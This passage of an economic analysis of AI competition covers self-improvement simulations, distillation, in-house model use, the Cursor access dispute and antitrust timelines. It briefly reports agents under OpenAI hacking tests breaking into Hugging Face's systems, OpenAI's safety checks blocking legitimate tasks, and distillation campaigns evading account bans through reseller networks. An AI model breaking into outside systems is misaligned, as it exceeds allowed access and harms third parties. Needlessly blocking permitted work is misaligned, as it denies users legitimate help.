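Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, simulated AI development with and without free exchange of improvements. He begins with the boost that an improvement in AI gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further improvements get harder. This ratio is much like the product in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and has the same threshold of 1.

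When there are several laboratories, each also benefits from the others' improvements. Suppose two identical laboratories each gain 0.7 points in the next generation for every point of their own improvement, and 0.4 for every point of their rival's. If both improve by 10 points, each then gains 7 points from its own improvement and 4 from its rival's, or 11 in total. Their gains therefore grow with each generation, whereas either laboratory's gains would shrink if it worked alone.

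Burtsev compared three arrangements. He measured progress on a scale from 0 (today's ability) to 1 (the limit of current methods). He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence at valuable tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He set the basic pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys, if AI did not speed up research.

| | Closed laboratories | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
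|---|---|---|---|
| How improvements spread | Mostly within each laboratory | Strongly between laboratories | Unevenly between blocs |
| Research effort | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Delay before an improvement helps research | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| Years until the first reaches AGI | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Years until the first reaches superintelligence | 16.5 | 12.6 | 13.4 |

In Burtsev's simulation, open research reaches superintelligence about four years before closed research, despite 20 per cent less effort and a longer delay. The stronger exchange of improvements must account for the difference, but Burtsev assumed its strength and describes all the strategic settings as illustrative. The simulation therefore shows how exchange could outweigh effort, but it doesn't establish that this happens in the actual industry.

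In the closed case, the leading laboratory starts at 1 and the others below it, and the gaps between them gradually widen. A leader that guards its methods can therefore extend its lead over its rivals while progressing more slowly than it would if everyone shared. A firm competing for customers might well accept that trade-off. However, the simulation doesn't include customers or prices, and the table gives years only for the first laboratory to arrive, so it doesn't show how far behind the others are.

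The fixed limit can also shrink a leader's advantage in ability, even if the follower stays the same number of years behind. In Burtsev's basic case without feedback, ability after *t* years is *t*/(24 + *t*), so progress slows as ability nears the limit. A follower two years behind trails the leader by 0.077 on this scale at the end of the leader's second year, but by only 0.022 when the leader reaches AGI in the 24th year. A new method that raised the limit would speed up progress again, and the same two-year lag could then open a larger gap.

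## How rivals copy and catch up

A lab that has fallen behind can invent better methods, rebuild the leader's methods, hire people who know them, or train its model on answers from the leader's model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examined whether these approaches could make up for a severe shortage of computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

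Copying a method narrows the gap between two firms only if the method helps the follower more than the leader. If it improves both by the same factor, a tenfold gap stays tenfold.

### Inventing better methods

A follower can match what the leader has already done by copying, but to overtake the leader it has to invent something better. That requires good researchers and enough chips for their experiments, and nobody can predict how long it will take.

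A small budget may even help a laboratory innovate. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning. A laboratory short of chips has good reason to try risky ideas that save computing power, and it loses much less if one fails than a laboratory planning an enormous training run.

Testing ideas takes chips, and some ideas help mainly at large scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves more computing power the larger the training run. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, reasoning models, and the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and training. That record gives little reason to expect poorer laboratories to invent faster, though it doesn't prove that such discoveries require a huge budget.

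### Rebuilding a known method

Once a laboratory shows that something works, others can skip much of the search. They may also try harder because they know that success is possible.

AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won a scientific competition in late 2020. About seven months later, a small academic team that had known only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design published a similar program, RoseTTAFold. DeepMind published its full method on the same day. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on the competition's measure of accuracy, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half as much computing power.

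OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, came out in September 2024 and works through a problem at length before answering. Several laboratories followed within months, including DeepSeek with R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's computing power, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch also mentions a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt the method in about two weeks. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real lags were longer than these dates suggest.

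A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The follower usually must also find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the research.

Leaders also copy followers, especially followers that publish their models, so Epoch AI doubts that rebuilding favours the follower by much. But the follower can still gain more from the exchange. Suppose a leader has found ten methods and a follower has found five different ones, and each method cuts the computing power needed for a given result by 20 per cent. The leader's five extra methods make it about three times as efficient, and it has ten times as many chips, so it has a 30-fold lead. If each firm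 then learns everything the other knows, the lead falls to 10-fold. Copying methods cannot remove the rest, which comes from the difference in chips.

Economists have measured these spillovers in other industries. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3 per cent when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10 per cent. That benefit is useful but far too small to replace nine-tenths of a computing budget.

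### Hiring the people who know

Researchers know things that no paper contains, such as which experiments failed. A rival that hires one of them can avoid repeating those failures, and the salary is small compared with the price of a large training run.

On balance, hiring probably helps the leaders more than the followers, partly because the leaders can pay more. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some people leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, but others move from universities to the richest laboratories.

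Founders are an exception, because they may accept less pay in return for owning part of the company. Diogo Almeida, whose research helped create ChatGPT, left OpenAI and co-founded the start-up TypeSafe AI. Its first model appeared nearly two years after he left, according to The Indian Express' *Meet Jev, the new AI model built to make decisions*. Even an expert from a leading laboratory may need a long time to turn their knowledge into a product.

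### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In the strict sense, the weaker model learns from the probabilities that the stronger one assigns to every possible next word. A rival usually sees only the finished answers and trains its model on those.

The follower needs access to the stronger model and a reasonably good model of its own, but it needs less data than one might expect. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to distill R1 into smaller models based on Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table compares their results with R1's on contest mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

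| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Scores fall as the models get smaller, but much faster on some benchmarks than on others. The smallest model, with a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters, keeps most of R1's MATH score but loses nearly two-thirds of R1's AIME score. Its GPQA score is not far above the 25 per cent that guessing would give. Judged on MATH alone, it would seem to have almost caught up with R1.

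The savings vary just as much. A distilled model needed several times less computing power in pretraining to reach the same GPQA score, but at least a hundred times less to reach the same MATH score. Epoch AI looked for models that kept their ability across many subjects. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it can explain at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch AI concludes, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the computing power a laboratory needs severalfold.

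Distilled models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, and their makers may have tuned them to particular benchmarks. Distillation also does not replace the long trial-and-error training that produces good reasoning, so a follower still has to build the software for that training and run it. A follower can distill only models it can query, so a leader can prevent rivals from distilling its best model by keeping it in-house.

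Distillation favours the follower more clearly than any other way to catch up. A leader can use it to make its own models cheaper, but a follower can use it to learn from a model it could not afford to train.

### Accusations against Chinese laboratories

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It described resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

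Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said all three wanted Claude's skill in reasoning, programming and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A rival can therefore start collecting a new model's answers within a day, though training on them takes longer.

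Nathan Lambert suggests that each exchange might contain about 10,000 tokens. At that length, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens, more than 30 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 1.5 billion, less than half of what it used to distil R1. Judging by volume alone, the alleged copying could have helped MiniMax a great deal but looks too small to explain much of DeepSeek's progress.

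Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses and account records, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same behaviour. Its post doesn't include those records, any reply from the accused firms, or an estimate of how much Claude's answers improved their models. Anthropic also has a stake in the debate over American controls on chip exports, which it supports. It argued that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended partly on copying and so did not show that the controls had failed.

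Anthropic called distillation a generally legitimate method but objected to the use of false accounts, breaches of its terms of service and access from a forbidden region. Fortune (2026) asked where misconduct ends and standard industry practice begins, and other laboratories' habits make that hard to answer. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of learning from its models, and Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic's own models might contain data from DeepSeek's. According to Banyan Hill, an investment publisher, Elon Musk testified that "Generally AI companies distill other AI companies."

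In July 2026, Anthropic's head of policy took the company's accusations of copying to Congress, and they now included Alibaba. Banyan Hill's newsletter on this gives the same figures as in February, 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges, so they are not evidence that the copying had grown.

### What a tenfold shortage costs

A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power is a little over three doublings behind. At 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index per doubling, it should score about 15 points lower, all else being equal. That is about a year's progress if the best models gain about 15 points a year. The table shows how much of this lag would remain if the follower could save computing power by distillation or other copying.

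| Follower's saving | Remaining shortage | Points behind | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 15 | 12 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 times | 7.8 | 6 months |
| 5 times | 2 times | 4.5 | 3.6 months |
| 10 times | None | 0 | None |

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best models. In this calculation, a four-month lag corresponds to a four- to fivefold saving in compute, which fits its guess that distillation saves several-fold. The agreement may be partly luck, because some makers of open-weight models are less than tenfold short of compute, and they also reproduce rivals' methods and invent their own. Total spending on chips is also a poor guide to the size of a single training run.

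Epoch AI, without doing this arithmetic, also thinks that laboratories with a tenth of the computing power probably can't fully make up the difference, though it doesn't rule this out if someone finds another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. It expects the size of this shortage to change. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls restrict what Chinese firms can buy. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Chinese firms can still smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and in the longer run China may make better ones.

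A lab with more chips can also run more AI systems as researchers. In April, Epoch AI thought this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-defined tasks, which makes the advantage harder to dismiss. If only the richest labs can pay for that speed, the gap in ability could widen even if the ratio of chips stays at ten to one.

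Shortages of computing power also limit how many customers a successful imitator can serve. Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, and many developers found it surprisingly close to the newest American models at a fraction of the price. According to Banyan Hill, Moonshot soon had to stop accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing power.

### How often the lead changes hands

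Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader on its Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed in first place for about seven weeks.

Frequent changes in first place show that, until mid-2026, no leader had improved fast enough to keep the others from passing it at their next releases. They do not prove that laboratories copy one another quickly. If two laboratories each released a better model every 14 weeks, one always seven weeks after the other, first place would change hands every seven weeks even if neither learned anything from its rival. The changes also do not show that a laboratory with a tenth of the chips can keep up.

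A seven-week lead is also too short to win many customers if they rarely think about switching. If 3 per cent reconsider their supplier each month, as in the slower garden-shop case, only about 5 per cent do so before another firm takes the lead.

The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so a lab that kept a much better model for its own researchers could be far ahead without ranking first. A single number also does not show the labs' different strengths, and the leader can change because of a difference too small for users to notice.

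Benchmarks probably overstate how capable some of the followers are. If a distilled model does better on well-known tests than in ordinary use, it is more than four months behind in practice. But the index leaves out price, and a customer may prefer a cheap model that is four months behind. Chinese models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, though Epoch AI warns that this sample is skewed, since most Claude users probably don't go through OpenRouter.

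The open-weight lag also depends on which companies publish their models. Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but the company later moved away from them, then said it would eventually offer open versions of its next generation. Baidu moved toward open models after DeepSeek published R1. If one strong laboratory stopped publishing, the lag could grow by months even if no company's technology had changed.

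### Copying a product

A company can copy a rival's product without matching the rival's best model. The economist Edwin Mansfield measured how long copying took in older industries. In a 1981 study of 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner found that imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original innovation on average and took about 70 per cent as long. Rivals imitated about 60 per cent of the patented innovations within four years. In a 1985 survey of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that details of a new product or process usually reached rivals within about a year.

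In those industries, a firm that knew how a product worked still had to develop its own version, test it and often build a factory. Copying software takes fewer steps, and a recent case suggests how quickly a well-equipped company can do it.

The start-up TypeSafe AI released a model called Jev on 15 September 2026. A program sends Jev a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a comment is spam, and Jev returns the probability of each answer instead of writing text. This makes it much faster and cheaper than a chatbot for routine decisions. Neely (2026), in *A two-year moat, copied in two weeks*, wrote that TypeSafe needed two years to build Jev and that Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, needed two weeks to copy it. He credits the claim to Michelle Chen, who runs Cloudflare's AI platform. He reports her saying that the hard part was over once TypeSafe had shown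 what the product was and what its interface should look like.

The two weeks match the public dates. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) announced the company's own decision models on 1 October, 16 days after Jev's launch. The two years are less exact, because they cover roughly the time since Almeida left OpenAI and so would include setting up a company and deciding what to build. Sixteen days is about 2 per cent of two years, or 9 per cent if Jev itself took only six months. Both figures are far below Mansfield's average of 70 per cent, though commentators picked this case because it was so fast.

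Cloudflare already had the chips, the customers and a way to reach them, and it had added Jev to its platform within days of the launch. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes Clef as "drop-in compatible" with Jev. A developer who uses Jev can switch by changing the model name and the address where the program sends its questions. Cloudflare thus copied the part of Jev that customers had learned to use, so switching took almost no work. It did not need TypeSafe's training method, which is still largely secret.

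Cloudflare published these comparisons of Jev with its own models, the larger Clef and the smaller Clef-flash. The prices are from early October, after a price cut for Clef-flash, and Jev's is its launch price.

| | Clef | Clef-flash | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bank customers' queries (BANKING77) | 94.2 | 90.9 | 79.7 |
| Sorting varied requests (CLINC150+OOS) | 97.4 | 66.8 | 89.3 |
| Median delay | 209 ms | 39 ms | 524 ms |
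| Price per million input tokens | $0.240 | $0.038 | $0.042 |

Clef is more accurate than Jev on both tests but costs nearly six times as much. Clef-flash is slightly cheaper than Jev and much faster, but does far worse at sorting varied requests. To reach that price, Cloudflare also reduced the amount of text its hosted version could take in at once. The scores are Cloudflare's own. Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* (2026) reported that Jev still seemed the strongest of its kind, though only on anecdotal evidence. Amazon and OpenAI had built similar models by then.

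TypeSafe had said it would extend Jev beyond its first form, but on 9 October, only 24 days after Jev's launch, Cloudflare released Clef-omni, a version that handles audio and video (*Introducing Clef-omni with full multimodality*, 2026). On 18 November, Cloudflare announced models for a different job, extracting data, in *An updated Clairic and Clairic-flash are now open-weight* (2026). Neely calls these an original product.

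If every improvement in Jev stayed exclusive for only half a month on average, a quality gap that grew by five points a month before copying could never exceed 2.5 points. Yet the first copies did not obviously ruin TypeSafe. More than 100,000 people joined its online community within a week, and on 22 September it had to pause new registrations for five days because of demand. Its chief executive claimed on 1 October that it had signed up a quarter of the Fortune 500. Clef appeared that same day, so the claim does not account for any customers Cloudflare took later.

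Neely argues that AI itself is making this kind of copying easier. The Clef case is weak evidence for that, because it mainly shows the value of a visible product and a company with everything else in place. His other example is more direct. Anthropic said that its newest model had cut the work of getting Claude to run on AMD's chips from as much as a year to about three days, and that the model wrote nearly all of the low-level code. If that holds for other companies' software, it weakens Nvidia, because the difficulty of moving programs away from its CUDA software has long helped keep customers on its chips.

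This is a company's account of its own product, and the task suits AI unusually well because the new program's results can be checked quickly against the old one's. Neely also accepts that integration, trust and switching costs still delay an imitator's revenue, even if they don't slow the copying.

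## Keeping the best AI in-house, and cutting rivals off

MiniMax could start collecting a new Claude model's answers within a day, and Cloudflare could offer a substitute for Jev after 16 days, because both products were on sale. Until a developer releases a model, rivals can't test it or train on its answers, and they may not know what it can do. They can still hire the developer's staff, which is slow, or steal its files, which is risky.

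Customers also depend on when the supplier releases a new model, and to whom. The insurers that rent the same model all get an improvement in the same week only if the supplier offers it to all of them at once. If the supplier keeps a new model for its own staff, or gives it to one insurer first, the others have nothing better to rent.

### Staff first

Developers use their models before they sell them. OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑6 Astra*, a post for business customers, that its staff had the model "weeks before launch". Its engineers used Astra to find out why Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was slow in a test environment. Their fix made each response start 25 times sooner but raised peak memory use by roughly 30 per cent.

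OpenAI did not say how many weeks its staff had Astra before the release. Willison guesses that they got it in late July 2026, when researchers' spending on AI agents suddenly climbed. The release began on 3 September, so staff would have had Astra to themselves for five or six weeks.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, wrote on 5 September that Astra was probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available. He said productivity had jumped so much that the company had moved some plans forward by six months and would ship the results at its developer conference instead of in mid-2027. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the post in full. The post is OpenAI's claim about its own product, and Sottiaux did not say which plans had moved. A firm can also bring a launch forward by adding staff or dropping features.

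The gain from exclusive use depends on how much faster the staff work and for how long. Suppose a leader's researchers do two weeks of ordinary research every week with an unreleased model, while a rival's do one and a half with the best model on sale. If the leader keeps the model to itself for six weeks, it gains three weeks of ordinary research on the rival. If it does this with three models a year, it gains nine weeks a year. If it always has a better model in-house than its rival can rent, it gains 26 weeks a year.

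Liberty asks whether such a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses", and a recent example from OpenAI may explain his worry. On 8 September, five days after it began releasing Astra, OpenAI announced a mathematical result from a next-generation model that it called significantly more capable. Customers were still getting access to Astra while OpenAI was using a better model. Liberty notes that this does not mean Astra helped to build its successor.

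The calculation also assumes that the rival has nothing better than what it can rent. If OpenAI and Anthropic each have an equally good unreleased model, neither gains an advantage over the other. Keeping a model in-house does more harm to a rival that has no frontier model of its own. According to Liberty, Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, but it can buy only the versions Anthropic sells.

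Some gains from keeping a model in-house last after the firm releases it. OpenAI has used Codex with Astra to program its own Jalapeño chip, and on selected parts of a language model the new code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Only OpenAI has this code, even though anyone can now rent Astra.

### Selected partners, then everyone else

A developer's next step is often to give a few outside firms access. Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Its staff had an early version from late February 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model but did not put it on general sale. It gave access to about a dozen named partners and some 40 other organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic,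 so Anthropic evidently did not choose them to keep rivals out.

OpenAI moved faster with Astra. According to Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), the company announced on 3 September that a limited set of organisations would get the model that day and that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the coming days. By the following week, the model was on sale to the public.

| Model | Staff only | Staff and selected partners | Ordinary customers |
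|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 6 weeks | About 9 weeks | Claude Fable 5, from 9 June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 to 6 weeks (Willison's guess) | At most 10 days | By 13 September 2026, without advanced cybersecurity work |

The nine weeks for Mythos Preview end with the introduction of Claude Fable 5, which seems to have been the first comparable model that ordinary customers could buy. Some customers may have waited longer. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the American government had restricted the deployment of Mythos and Fable on security grounds.

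Early access gives a partner an advantage over its own competitors. OpenAI mentioned in its announcement that Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, tested Astra before the launch. If Harvey needed a month to adapt its product to a new model, it could have an improved version ready on the day a competitor started adapting its own. The advantage would last about a month, unless OpenAI also gave Harvey the next model early.

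The public may also get a weaker version. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first, then members of a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary users get a model that refuses much of this work. OpenAI also warned that its safety checks might sometimes stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security.

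The restriction matters a great deal to a security company and hardly at all to Alder, the garden-tool shop. The research firm Futurum Group makes the general point in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* that the abilities businesses can buy are by design a step behind what the laboratories know their models can do.

### Delays and pauses

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer is holding a model back to gain an advantage, because there are other good reasons to wait. OpenAI said it needed more computing capacity before it could offer Astra widely, according to Reporter.gr. Safety was another reason, because OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with suitable tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

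Delaying a model's release lengthens a developer's lead, while pausing development shortens it. During a release delay, the developer's staff can go on using the model while rivals wait longer for access to it. But the developer loses sales. A laboratory with 30 billion dollars of yearly revenue that expects a new model to add 20 per cent would lose about 700 million dollars in a six-week delay. Christiano bases his argument against secretive projects on this loss.

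If the developer also stops training, it loses time and gains nothing on its rivals. OpenAI paused certain training runs for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after agents it was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives that incident and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons for the pause. OpenAI did not restart a large run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

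At the recent pace of about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two weeks without progress would set a laboratory back about 0.6 points, more than half the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Two weeks is also more than a quarter of the seven weeks that the median leader has stayed in first place. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so it was probably set back less.

Safety rules can also shorten the period of exclusive use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a behavioural test that a model must now pass before staff may use it. If every laboratory adopted such a test and took it seriously, each would start using its own best model later.

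### Renting from a competitor

A firm that builds its product on a rented model faces a further danger if the supplier sells a similar product. The supplier can refuse to renew the contract, withhold new versions, limit the number of requests, or set prices that leave the firm no profit.

Willison gives Astra's list price as 10 dollars per million input tokens and 50 dollars per million output tokens. Suppose a small company sells a coding tool that runs on Astra, and a customer uses a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a month. The company pays OpenAI 15 dollars for this and spends 3 dollars on everything else, so it makes a profit of 2 dollars if it charges 20. If OpenAI sold an equally good tool for 17 dollars, the company would lose a dollar per customer by matching that price. OpenAI could still make money, because running the model costs it less than 15 dollars.

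Cutting the company off entirely is riskier for the supplier. Suppose the supplier earns 10 dollars a month from each customer who uses its model through the company's tool and 30 dollars from each who uses the supplier's own tool. The cut-off pays only if more than a third of the affected customers move to the supplier's tool. Far fewer will move if the company can switch them to another laboratory's model that is nearly as good. The most exposed firms are those whose product works well with only one model and whose customers could easily use the supplier's product instead.

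### Cursor and OpenAI

Cursor, a code editor that trains its models on users' reactions, had been an OpenAI customer for nearly four years when SpaceX bought its parent company. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, agreed to the 60-billion-dollar purchase because it wanted a coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, according to Fortune (2026). The purchase, an all-stock deal according to Shah and Kalia, closed on 14 August.

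Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end the contract. It proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, which gave Cursor the longest notice the contract provided for, and said Cursor would get no future models in the meantime. Cursor could choose an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

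OpenAI's stated reason was distrust. It wrote that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The violation was distillation, so OpenAI had a specific reason to fear that a Musk company would use access to its models to copy them. The decision also suited OpenAI commercially. IDC argues in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that it turned access to models into a competitive tool and strengthened Codex.

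The immediate damage to Cursor looked small. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, though he had good reason to play down the loss. Cursor could still offer Claude and its own Composer models. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Truell also said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure".

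Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in parts of Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists the features that would not have worked this way, including the Tab suggestion tool and cloud agents. OpenAI also recommended its own Codex extension, and developers who took that advice would have become Codex users inside Cursor's editor.

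OpenAI did not carry out the shutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date. SpaceX replaced the Cursor name with Grok Build on 30 November, and on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models, including the GPT-6 family, available in Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal has stronger protections over how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the price.

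OpenAI did not explain its change of mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may want the revenue before it sells shares to the public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it reportedly already does to Anthropic for 1.25 billion dollars a month. If that is right, SpaceX could bargain because it had data centres that OpenAI needed, and a start-up without any would have had much less to offer.

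Withholding new models had an effect even without a shutoff. If OpenAI kept to its notice, Cursor's users could not choose Astra under Cursor's own contract from 3 September to 2 December. That is about twice as long as OpenAI's staff had Astra to themselves.

### The airlines that owned the booking systems

Airlines fought over similar access decades earlier. In 1976 American Airlines and United Airlines began installing their computer reservation systems, Sabre and Apollo, in travel agencies. An agent typed in a route and a date, and the system listed the available flights, including those of other airlines. Most agencies used only one system.

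The airlines that owned the reservation systems ranked their own flights first. Busy travel agents made most of their bookings from the first screen, so a rival's cheaper or more convenient flight could lose customers because it appeared on the second. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress that this preference was the competitive reason for building the system. The owners also charged some competing airlines much higher booking fees than others.

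The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated U.S. airlines, banned biased rankings and discriminatory fees in 1984, eight years after the reservation systems had reached travel agents. The rules stopped the most obvious abuse, but the systems' owners could still charge every airline the same high fee. Several airlines also sued American and United under general competition law, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 1991 because the systems did not give their owners the power to eliminate competition in air travel.

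In the Cursor case, the closest equivalent to Sabre is Cursor itself. Travel agents chose between airlines on Sabre's screens, and developers choose between models in Cursor. SpaceX now owns Cursor and makes one of the competing models, so it could place its own model at the top of the list or have Cursor's automatic setting pick it more often. Developers would probably notice a bad model sooner than travel agents noticed a missing flight, and they can change editors more easily than an agency could replace its terminals.

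### What competition authorities can do

In the United States, even a monopolist is generally free to choose its customers. The main exception comes from a 1985 Supreme Court ruling against a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen and had ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The company had given up a profitable arrangement to weaken a competitor. In 2004 the court described that case as close to the outer limit of antitrust liability.

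OpenAI also moved to end a long-standing arrangement with a competitor. But a court would first ask whether OpenAI had a monopoly, which is hard to argue when it supplied 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic. The government brought a similar complaint against Facebook for denying competing apps access to its platform. A federal judge ruled in 2021 that Facebook's general policy of refusing access to competitors was lawful, and the government lost the rest of the case in 2025.

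The European Union goes further against dominant firms. Under a 1998 judgment about newspaper delivery in Austria, a dominant firm's refusal to supply another firm is illegal if it would eliminate all competition from that firm, has no objective justification, and leaves that firm with no real alternative. In 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court relaxed the last condition for platforms developed for other companies to use as well as the owner. The relaxed rule might apply to a dominant AI developer that sells access to thousands of firms, but probably not to a model it has never offered to outsiders. Keeping a model in-house is therefore legally safer than selling it and then cutting off one customer.

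British law on dominant firms is similar. Since 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can also give a large digital firm "strategic market status" and then impose rules on how it treats other businesses. The EU's Digital Markets Act bans designated "gatekeepers" from ranking their own services above competitors'. Under both laws, as under the airline rules of 1984, an authority need not prove new harm each time a firm breaks the rules. However, the European act covers only the services it lists, and AI models are not a separate category on the original list.

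These cases show how long the procedures take:

| Case | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Microsoft withheld technical information from makers of competing server software | Complaint, December 1998 | Decision against Microsoft, March 2004 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU: Google ranked its own shopping service first | Investigation, November 2010 | Decision against Google, June 2017 | 6 years 7 months |
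| US: Facebook, partly over access for competing apps | Lawsuit, December 2020 | Government lost, November 2025 | 4 years 11 months |
| UK: Google's status in search | Investigation, January 2025 | Strategic market status, October 2025 | 9 months |
| Italy: Meta barred competing AI chatbots from WhatsApp | New terms, October 2025 | Temporary order against Meta, December 2025 | About 2 months |

The Microsoft decision took about 39 times as long as the median lead on Epoch AI's index. Even the CMA's nine months cover only the first step, because it sets the rules afterwards. A fine or an order after five years may deter other firms, but it can't bring back customers who left in the first few months.

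Competition authorities can act faster by issuing temporary orders. Italy's authority did so before Meta's new terms had taken full effect for existing chatbots. The European Commission can also issue such orders but rarely has. An authority that moved as quickly as Italy's could have acted in the 11 weeks between OpenAI's notice to Cursor and the proposed shutoff. The order would have required OpenAI to continue an existing service. Ordering a laboratory to release a model that only its staff had used would be much harder to justify, especially if the laboratory said the model was not yet safe.

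## How fast customers and revenue follow a better AI

Whether customers leave a firm within months depends largely on how often they reconsider their supplier. In the garden-shop example, this made the biggest difference to Alder's market share. AI buyers probably vary widely in how often they reconsider. Some developers change models within days of a release, while a large bank may take months to approve one.

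### Why customers don't move at once

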